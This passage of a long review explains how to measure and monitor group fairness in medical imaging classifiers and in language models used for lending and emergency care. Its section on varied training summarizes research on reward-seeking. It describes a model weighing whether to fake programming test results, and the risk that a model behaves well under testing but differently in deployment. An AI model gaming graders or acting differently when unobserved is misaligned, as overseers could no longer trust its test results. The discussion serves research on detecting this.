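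*FairREAD* (2024) describes another option, a model that learns an image representation without demographic information, then combines that representation with the patient's recorded attributes and uses a separate cut-off for each subgroup. After training on CheXpert, the model was more accurate and fairer on MIMIC-CXR than the comparison methods, though the test covered only two diseases.

### Later studies and medical foundation models

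More recent work confirms that gaps are common, but attributes many of them to the cut-off. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues built 117 chest X-ray classifiers on nine public image encoders (pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers). In the Boston data, the difference in false-positive rates between racial groups was statistically significant for 107 of the 117, with a median of 12 points. At Stanford it was significant for 54, with a median of 6 points. The difference in AUC was not significant for any classifier at either hospital.

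This happens when one group's scores are higher overall. Suppose healthy patients' scores average 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, sick patients' scores average 2 higher in each group, and each of these four sets of scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is 0.92 in each group. With a cut-off of 1, the model wrongly flags 16% of healthy patients in A and 31% in B, and misses 16% of sick patients in A and 7% in B. If another hospital's equipment raises group B's scores by another 0.5, the model wrongly flags 50% of B's healthy patients, but the AUC in each group is still 0.92. In the 2024 study, Yang and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, so shifts like this could explain much of why accuracy carried over and fairness didn't.

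The error rates fit this account. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical classifier wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays and 28% of White patients', but detected 50% of disease in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. Pretraining on racially balanced data didn't help. The median difference in false-positive rates was 9.6 percentage points after balanced pretraining and 9.3 for an encoder with random parameters.

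Lotfinia and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to examine the cut-off before retraining a model, although they didn't test whether changing it works. Their result doesn't prove that the models rank patients equally well in every racial group, because the median difference in AUC in Boston was 0.06 and a difference typically had to exceed 0.08 to be significant. Between age groups, where Yang and colleagues found the widest gaps, AUC differed significantly within hospitals for 64 of the 117 classifiers, so adjusting the cut-off alone would not be enough.

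Medical foundation models, which are pretrained on large collections and can be applied to many diagnoses, have not removed the problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images, it was about as accurate as three radiologists but had wider gaps in underdiagnosis between demographic groups. The comparison by race is uncertain because only about 36 of those images would be of Black patients if their share matched that of the full collection. In PadChest, a Spanish dataset with many more patients, 31 of 48 findings had a gap between the sexes of more than 5 points, and 45 had an age gap of more than 20 points. CheXzero also strongly encoded age, sex and race, while radiologists did little better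 than chance at identifying a patient's race from the same images.

Foundation models differ a good deal in how evenly they perform across groups. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) reports F1 gaps of 2.5 to 12.6 points between the sexes (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). A brain-scan model in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) had similar AUCs across most demographic groups. Its main gaps were between makes of scanner, probably because one manufacturer's machines had produced most of the pretraining scans. A hospital should therefore include scanner make among the groups it tests.

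The evidence partly supports reducing the demographic information a model encodes. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased the demographic information that a linear classifier could read from three encoders' outputs, and age gaps in underdiagnosis narrowed. But they tested on patients from the same collection and used the test patients to fit the erasure. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, used a similar penalty to narrow gaps in the quality of automatically written X-ray reports. They also found that several existing models wrote worse reports for White patients, the largest group in the Boston data, which group size alone can't explain. *FairEnc* (2026) reports that a model trained for fairness on eye images kept the smallest gaps on a new dataset, but lost accuracy there, which it had not done on the original data.

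Together, these studies confirm that gaps persist across hospitals and that weaker encoding often goes with smaller gaps. None of them compared the selection rules again at new hospitals, so the advice on selection still depends on the 2024 study.

### Testing and monitoring on local patients

A hospital with its own labelled cases can measure a model's fairness directly instead of predicting it from another hospital's data, but getting enough cases is difficult. With 100 sick patients in each of two groups and a miss rate of 20% in both, the estimated difference in miss rates has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. With 400 in each group, the standard error falls to 2.8 points. If 3.4% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, as in Boston, finding 400 cases takes about 11,800 X-rays per group.

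Unlabelled images can reduce the amount of labelling an audit needs. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) describes an audit of a heart-enlargement model that used 500 labelled X-rays and 64,740 unlabelled ones. Adding the unlabelled images cut the variance of the estimated gap between the sexes by 61% for true-positive rates and by about half for false-positive rates. Matching that precision for true-positive rates with labelled images alone would take roughly 1,280 of them.

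The hospital should also count patients rather than images, because several X-rays of one person are not independent evidence. When Lotfinia and colleagues randomly shuffled race among patients, a test that treated every image as independent found a statistically significant difference in false-positive rates 52% of the time. A test that resampled whole patients found one 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

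Fairness can change after a model goes into use, which *Emerging algorithmic bias* calls "fairness drift". Many hospitals would not notice this drift. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after installing them in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of frameworks for buying and monitoring AI. Of those frameworks, 84% covered planning, 24% covered continuous improvement and none explained when to retire a tool.

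Some changes can be detected without diagnoses. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a classifier to distinguish old retinal images from new ones. If it does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the population or the equipment has changed. With 500 training images and 500 test images, it always detected a shift in image quality or in patients' other illnesses. To detect a change in the mix of men and women 79% of the time, it needed 30,000 training images. Changes towards ethnic groups that were rare in the original data were easier to detect than a change towards the largest group, which helps because rare groups are often the worst served.

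If a hospital records age and sex, it can count patients in each group instead. The classifier is more useful for changes nobody records, but it can't show whether the model's errors have changed. *TRIAGE* recommends watching the distribution of predicted risks while diagnoses are pending, then checking accuracy on new patients at regular intervals. It recommends doing both by subgroup, since results for a small group can drift while the overall average stays stable.

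Hospitals have to look for missed disease deliberately, because radiologists might not look at an X-ray again once the model has called it normal. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of these X-rays, and warns that incident reports alone would probably miss too much. Suppose the model calls 4,000 women's X-rays normal and flags 1,000, of which radiologists confirm 320 as diseased. They re-read a random 500 of the X-rays called normal and find disease in 10, or 2%, which implies about 80 missed cases among the 4,000. The estimated miss rate is 80 / (80 + 320) = 20%, with a standard error of about 5 points. The hospital can make the same estimate for men, and combine several months' results to compare the two rates more precisely.

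### A procedure for a hospital

1. Decide with clinicians which error does the most harm, and set the highest rate of it that is acceptable in any group. Include age bands and scanner types among the groups.
2. Ask each developer for error rates by group at every test site separately. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US regulator, the FDA, did not require testing on outside data, so some developers may have none.
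3. Discard models that are clearly less accurate than the best. If there is no local data yet, prefer the remaining model that encodes least about the attribute, unless the attribute is medically relevant to the disease.
4. Run the shortlisted models on local patients without showing doctors the results. Have radiologists label a random sample, with extra patients from small groups, and choose the model that best meets the limits from step 1.
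5. If a group's error rate is too high, compare AUC and calibration across groups. If AUC is similar, try another cut-off, after checking whether the law and the hospital's own policy allow cut-offs to differ by group. If AUC is lower in that group, look for another model or better data. Test any repair on patients who played no part in designing it.
6. Once the model is in use, track patient mix, equipment, predicted risks and the share of X-rays flagged in each group every month. Re-read random "normal" X-rays throughout the year, and repeat the full test after any change of scanner, software or referral policy.
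7. Agree in advance what happens when a group's error rate exceeds its limit. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists the main options as recalibrating the model, retraining it, restricting its use or withdrawing it, depending on the risk. Until the hospital has fixed the problem, a radiologist should read every X-ray from the affected group.

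## Testing general-purpose models group by group

A lender can count how many of its past loans went to people with short credit histories. But a bank that uses a large language model such as GPT or Claude to read loan applications can't calculate a group's share of the model's training data or the density ratio, because the leading developers don't publish those data. The bank therefore can't tell whether a group is underrepresented or OOD. The same model may also answer customers' letters and translate documents, and it may work well for a group in one task and badly in another. The bank also has to choose which groups to check, because nobody supplies a list.

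Even a published list of training groups could mislead readers about which groups are new to a model. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict how groups of Singaporeans had answered the World Values Survey, then tested them on combinations of attributes missing from the training set. One of these "unseen" groups was Malay Muslims. Nearly all Malays in Singapore are Muslim, and the training set included Malays as a group, so the models had already learned from the answers of much the same people.

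### Choosing groups without the training data

A tester has to replace the missing information with comparisons she can make from outside:

| Substitute | What to compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The same questions in English and in Tamil | A translation may be harder than the original |
| Dialect | The same request in standard English and in a regional dialect | Invented dialect may differ from what people write |
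| Kind of user | Real requests from new and experienced customers, or from young and old ones | People who gave up on the service are missing |
| Rarity of the case | Salaried applicants and seasonal workers with three employers | Rare cases may be harder for any model |
| Kind of input | Typed figures and photographs of payslips | Image quality may differ between customers |

The amount of public text in a language roughly indicates its share of the training data. The bank can estimate how rare each kind of case is from how often it appears in the bank's own records. Some models also output the probability of a piece of text. A low probability suggests that the text is unlike the training data, though spelling mistakes lower it too.

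People's intuition about which questions are difficult is a poor guide to which ones a model will get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) consists of questions meant to be easy for people. Human testers did worst on mathematics and reasoning (76% and 77% correct) and best on questions about pictures (84%), while the language models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures. Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). A bank that asked its staff which cases were difficult might test the model on complicated interest calculations and overlook photographs of payslips.

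Attributes can also matter in combination. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added attributes to existing fairness questions that mention only one, for example changing "female employee" to "older female employee", while keeping the right answer the same. They made 479,066 such questions and tested ten models. They counted right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately because the two can cancel out. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. If the added attribute turns 45 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right, accuracy is still 90%, although 90 answers have changed. On questions with definite answers, Zhang and colleagues found changes in both directions even where the average hardly moved. Some of these changes may come from faulty questions, since human reviewers approved only 93.5% of the sample they checked.

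The direction of a model's bias for one combination of attributes doesn't predict its direction for another. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) gave six models questions with enough information to identify the right answer. When the questions combined race with social class, the models were more accurate if the right answer fitted a stereotype. When the questions combined race with gender, five of the six were more accurate if the right answer contradicted a stereotype.

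Testing every combination of attributes is impractical. Four attributes with five values each define 625 groups, so a test of 5,000 questions would have only eight per group. The tester should choose a few combinations that matter for the task and write them down before seeing any results.

### When the worst group is only the unluckiest

Suppose the bank tests a model on 50 groups with 100 questions each, and the true accuracy is 90% in every group. Each group's observed score has a standard error of 3 points, so the lowest of the 50 scores will be about 83% on average, purely by chance. A report that accuracy was "90% overall but only 83% in the worst group" would describe a gap that doesn't exist. The usual margin of error around the 83% wouldn't correct this, because it is valid only if the tester picked the group before seeing the scores.

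With 400 questions per group, the expected lowest score rises to about 86.5%. Dividing the original 5,000 questions into ten groups of 500 raises it to about 88%, but a larger group's score can hide a smaller group within it on which the model performs poorly.

One correction is to set a stricter threshold for calling a group worse than the rest, such as a score of 79% or lower. If all 50 groups have a true accuracy of 90%, there is only a 4% chance that any of them scores that low. But the tester would flag a group with a true accuracy of 80%, and so twice the usual error rate, only 44% of the time.

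Retesting is usually better. The tester runs the model on 400 new questions for each of the five lowest-scoring groups. A group with a true accuracy of 80% will be among those five about nine times in ten, and it should again score about 80%. Groups that scored low by chance will return to about 90%. Retesting takes 2,000 extra questions, and the tester should report only the new scores as estimates for those groups.

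If new questions aren't available, she can pull each score towards the average:

adjusted score = average + (1 − noise variance / observed variance) × (score − average).

If the groups' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points when chance alone would produce 3, each group's distance from the average is multiplied by 1 − 3²/5² = 0.64. A group that scored 78% when the average was 90% then gets an adjusted score of 90 − 0.64 × 12 = 82.3%. Adjusted scores are more accurate on average, but they make a truly exceptional group look more ordinary than it is.

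### Fairness scores depend on the test

More questions won't help if the score depends on how the tester asks them. A common test, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions to measure whether a model's answers follow social stereotypes. Its bias score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same questions in 22 formats. The formats differed only in how the choices appeared (with letters, numbers or bullets, for instance) and whether the model had to answer before or after giving its reasons. The paper averages the results of five runs for each format.

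Here are some of the scores for one model, GLM 4.7 Flash, on questions with enough information to answer:

| Topic | Score furthest from zero | Score closest to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | +0.079 | −0.005 |
| Race or ethnicity | +0.109 | +0.008 |
| Religion | −0.109 | −0.005 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.145 | +0.005 |

A tester could find a clear bias or almost none, depending on the format. Tang and colleagues also stress that some scores change sign, but the reversed scores in this table are so close to zero that they are better read as no bias than as bias in the opposite direction. The models' rankings also changed a great deal. On some topics, a model could rank near the top with one format and near the bottom with another.

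For a typical model and topic, format explained between 55% and 90% of the variance in scores, depending on the score. The only other source of variance in the calculation was repeating the same test. With 22 formats and five runs of each, chance alone would make format seem to explain about 19%, so format matters much more than random variation between runs. Because the calculation left out differences between models, it doesn't show whether format matters more than those differences.

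Tang and colleagues propose watching how models behave in conversation, which they call in-situ evaluation. Two copies of a model discuss a question. One has an assigned identity, such as "a Black physician", and the other has none. The researchers measure how often a copy gives way:

shift rate = P(new answer = other copy's previous answer | their previous answers differed).

They then compare shift rates between identities. If a copy gives way in 30% of disagreements as a White physician and 24% as a Black one, the difference is 6 points. Across 8 million conversations with eight open-weight models, some patterns appeared on all three question sets. In several models, copies with a Black, older or female identity gave way less often than those with a White, young or male one. GLM 4.7 Flash gave way more often when told that the other copy was Black rather than White.

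Agreement across three sets of questions is better evidence than a single bias score, but the researchers used only one prompt format. They argue that any effect of the format cancels out because it applies to both sides of each comparison. This holds if the format changes every shift rate equally, but not if it changes how strongly the model reacts to a particular identity, which they didn't test. It is also unclear what a difference in shift rates between two copies of a model would mean for a bank's customers.

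### One gap narrows while another widens

Whether a model seems to have become fairer can also depend on the choice of disparity measure. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned seven small open-weight models, training them further on the most common survey answers of 50 groups, with the same number of questions for each group. Average accuracy on 48 other groups rose from 45% to 62%.

Tan and colleagues measured disparity as the difference between the highest and lowest group scores, divided by the highest. After fine-tuning, disparity in accuracy fell from 0.240 to 0.179, but disparity in error size (how far the predicted answer was from the right one, as a share of the scale) rose by 0.056. They conclude that fine-tuning made more groups' predictions correct but reduced the size of errors unequally across groups.

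The results for groups defined by age and ethnicity, averaged over the seven models, suggest another explanation:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highest group accuracy | 48.9% | 67.7% |
| Lowest group accuracy | 38.1% | 55.2% |
| Difference | 10.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Difference divided by highest | 22% | 18% |
| Largest group error | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| Smallest group error | 0.232 | 0.145 |
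| Difference | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Difference divided by largest | 26% | 33% |

Both conclusions reverse when the gaps are measured as simple differences, because the accuracy gap widened and the gap in error size narrowed. Ratios give the opposite result because they divide one group's score by another's, and accuracy went up while errors went down. On both accuracy and error size, the worst-off group in the table did much better after fine-tuning. A tester who reports only a ratio, or only a difference, can make the same change look fair or unfair, whereas the groups' scores are harder to misread.

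The right answers are also less certain for small groups. Tan and colleagues required at least 30 respondents per group, and some groups had only 36 or 37. If the most common answer leads the next by 5 percentage points in a group of 36, that lead is about two people. Some of the model's apparent errors on small groups may therefore come from the survey.

### How to report the worst group

1. Describe the task and the most harmful kind of error. List the groups before running the test.
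2. Use the same questions for every group where possible, changing only the language, dialect or attribute. Otherwise one group may score lower because its questions were harder.
3. Ask each question in several formats and more than once. Report the range of each group's scores across formats as well as the average.
4. Record refusals separately. A refusal may be correct when a question can't be answered, but a customer who asks an ordinary question and gets no reply has received bad service.
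5. If another model grades the answers, have people check a sample from every group. A grader that misreads a dialect would create a gap of its own.
6. Retest the lowest groups on new questions. Several versions of one question are weaker evidence than the same number of separate questions, so calculate margins of error by question family.
7. Publish the number of questions, the score and the margin of error for every group, followed by the worst retested score and the gap. If a group was too small to test, name it.

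### Language models in lending and emergency medicine

The most direct tests of loan and clinical decisions change only the description of the person. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants. The differences were largest for applicants with low credit scores and for risky loans, so an average over all applicants would have understated the disparity in those cases. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap.

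That remedy takes little effort, but Tang and colleagues' results are a reason to test it in several wordings. It also solves only part of the lender's problem. A model that treats identical files identically may still be wrong twice as often about people with thin files. Measuring that difference requires loan outcomes, which a comparison of recommendations doesn't provide.

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details, one with no social description of the patient and 31 each with a different description. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the description said the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental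 health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes.

Some of these errors give a patient an unnecessary assessment and others cause a patient to miss a useful scan, so which group is worst off depends on which harm the tester counts. Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the studies' methods are more useful to a bank or hospital today than their exact figures.

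### Is consistency a kind of worst-group accuracy?

*Humanity's First Exam* measures a different weakness, failure on easy questions that a model usually gets right. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three variants with changes such as new names or a new layout. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times, then used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

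The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures don't estimate reliability in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly.

Consistency resembles worst-group accuracy in that a good result on one variant can't make up for a bad result on another. The difference lies in the order of two operations. Let Z_j be 1 if the model gets variant j right and 0 if it doesn't. Then

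average over families of min_j Z_j ≤ min_j of (average over families of Z_j).

Consistency is the share of questions a model answers correctly in every variant. Worst-group accuracy treats each kind of variant as a group and takes the lowest group's accuracy. Suppose 100 questions each have four versions, one per dialect, and the model fails five questions in each dialect. Worst-group accuracy is then 95%. If the model fails the same five questions in every dialect, consistency is also 95%. If the failures fall on 20 different questions, consistency is only 80%, even though accuracy is the same in every dialect. A low consistency score therefore doesn't show that any group gets worse results than another.

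In Kelly and colleagues' data, failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 95.6% of the original questions and 93.2% of the variants correctly on all four attempts, so neither kind was much harder than the other. Its overall rate was 93.8%. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of the four-question families, close to the actual 80.5%.

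Some failures did follow a pattern across models. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. A tester could collect questions that many models fail, look for a shared feature, such as partly hidden objects, and treat questions with that feature as a new group. The tester would then need new questions to confirm the pattern, for the reason given above.

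The results by type of question are closer to an ordinary group comparison. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency on mathematical and symbolic questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its consistency on questions about pictures rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Picture questions went from 12 points ahead to 28 points behind. For a bank, this could mean that paying for more reasoning helps customers who type in their income much more than those who photograph a payslip.

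Measuring consistency tests fairness when the variants differ only in the person described. The bank could write four variants of each loan application and count how often the model reaches the right decision on all four. It should also report accuracy for each variant, since a model whose errors all fall on one group could have the same consistency score as a model whose errors are spread across groups.

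### Does varied training solve the problem?

One possible remedy is to train a model on so many languages, tasks and kinds of user that few cases are unfamiliar. Tan and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this, because training on 50 groups improved predictions for 48 others. But accuracy still differed greatly between groups when each was given the same number of questions.

Reinforcement learning raises a further problem. In this process, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for how traits spread during such training. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. These include careful reading but also reward-seeking, which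 *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines as actively reasoning about what would lead to high reward and acting accordingly.

Variety could have this effect because it gives general strategies more chances to earn reward than specialized ones, whether or not the developer wants general strategies. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If all of them are on one task, a habit that works only on that task can earn reward 10,000 times. If the developer divides them evenly among 100 tasks, that habit can earn reward only 100 times, while a strategy that works on every task can still earn it 10,000 times.

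This is another case of the weakness in domain generalization. Every training task has a grader, just as all the borrowers in the earlier example came from the region with the factory, so adding more tasks doesn't penalize a strategy that depends on satisfying the grader. A model that learned this strategy might behave well in every group of a test but differently in use, when nothing indicates that its output will be graded.

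A model can seek reward without cheating. In one of Meinke's examples, a model reasons that it could fake the results of a programming test but that a grader would probably catch it, so it does the task properly. Testing accuracy by group would not distinguish this model from one that did the task without considering faking the results.

The evidence for the prediction is still limited. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking could become dominant even from a very rare start if training was varied enough. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the underlying idea of selection. It trained a model on mathematics problems and tracked features of the model's internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether the feature became stronger or weaker. This supports the mechanism but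 doesn't show that variety leads to reward-seeking.

Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning what their grader liked and what some other authority, such as users, liked. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests the effect may depend on the model or its training.

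Varied training is a good way to cover more groups and wordings, but it may not teach the intended behaviour. A tester can check for this by comparing each group's results on obvious tests with its results on tasks that look like ordinary work.

### What remains untested

Some of the earlier results apply to language models by logic alone, while others are only hypotheses until someone tests them:

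| Result from credit or medicine | Status for language models |
|---|---|
| Worst-group risk limits the average error for any mix of groups | Holds for any fixed list of groups, if each group's requests stay the same |
| More examples can't supply information that is missing from a thin file | Holds for the same file. Whether a language model can find useful evidence in letters or bank statements is a separate question |
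| Group DRO can help when a model relies on a pattern that fails in a small group | Tan and colleagues balanced the groups but didn't train for the worst one |
| X-ray models that encoded less about patients' groups had smaller gaps at new hospitals | None of the studies above tested this. A language model can often infer a person's group from a name or dialect |
| A different cut-off can correct a group's error rates | Requires a numerical risk that stays stable when the prompt changes, which these studies didn't measure |

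Multicalibration would also need stable probabilities. Fairness transfers weakly between hospitals, which is a reason to expect that it will also transfer weakly when a language model moves from one task to another. However, the studies above compared question sets and formats rather than workplaces.

A bank could test several of these points on its own past loans. It would remove the outcomes from the files, ask the language model for a probability of default in several formats, and compare the model's errors in each group with those of a tuned tree ensemble. Public credit datasets are a poor substitute because the language model may have been trained on them, outcomes included. The bank's records avoid that problem if they have never been public, but they still leave out every applicant the bank refused.
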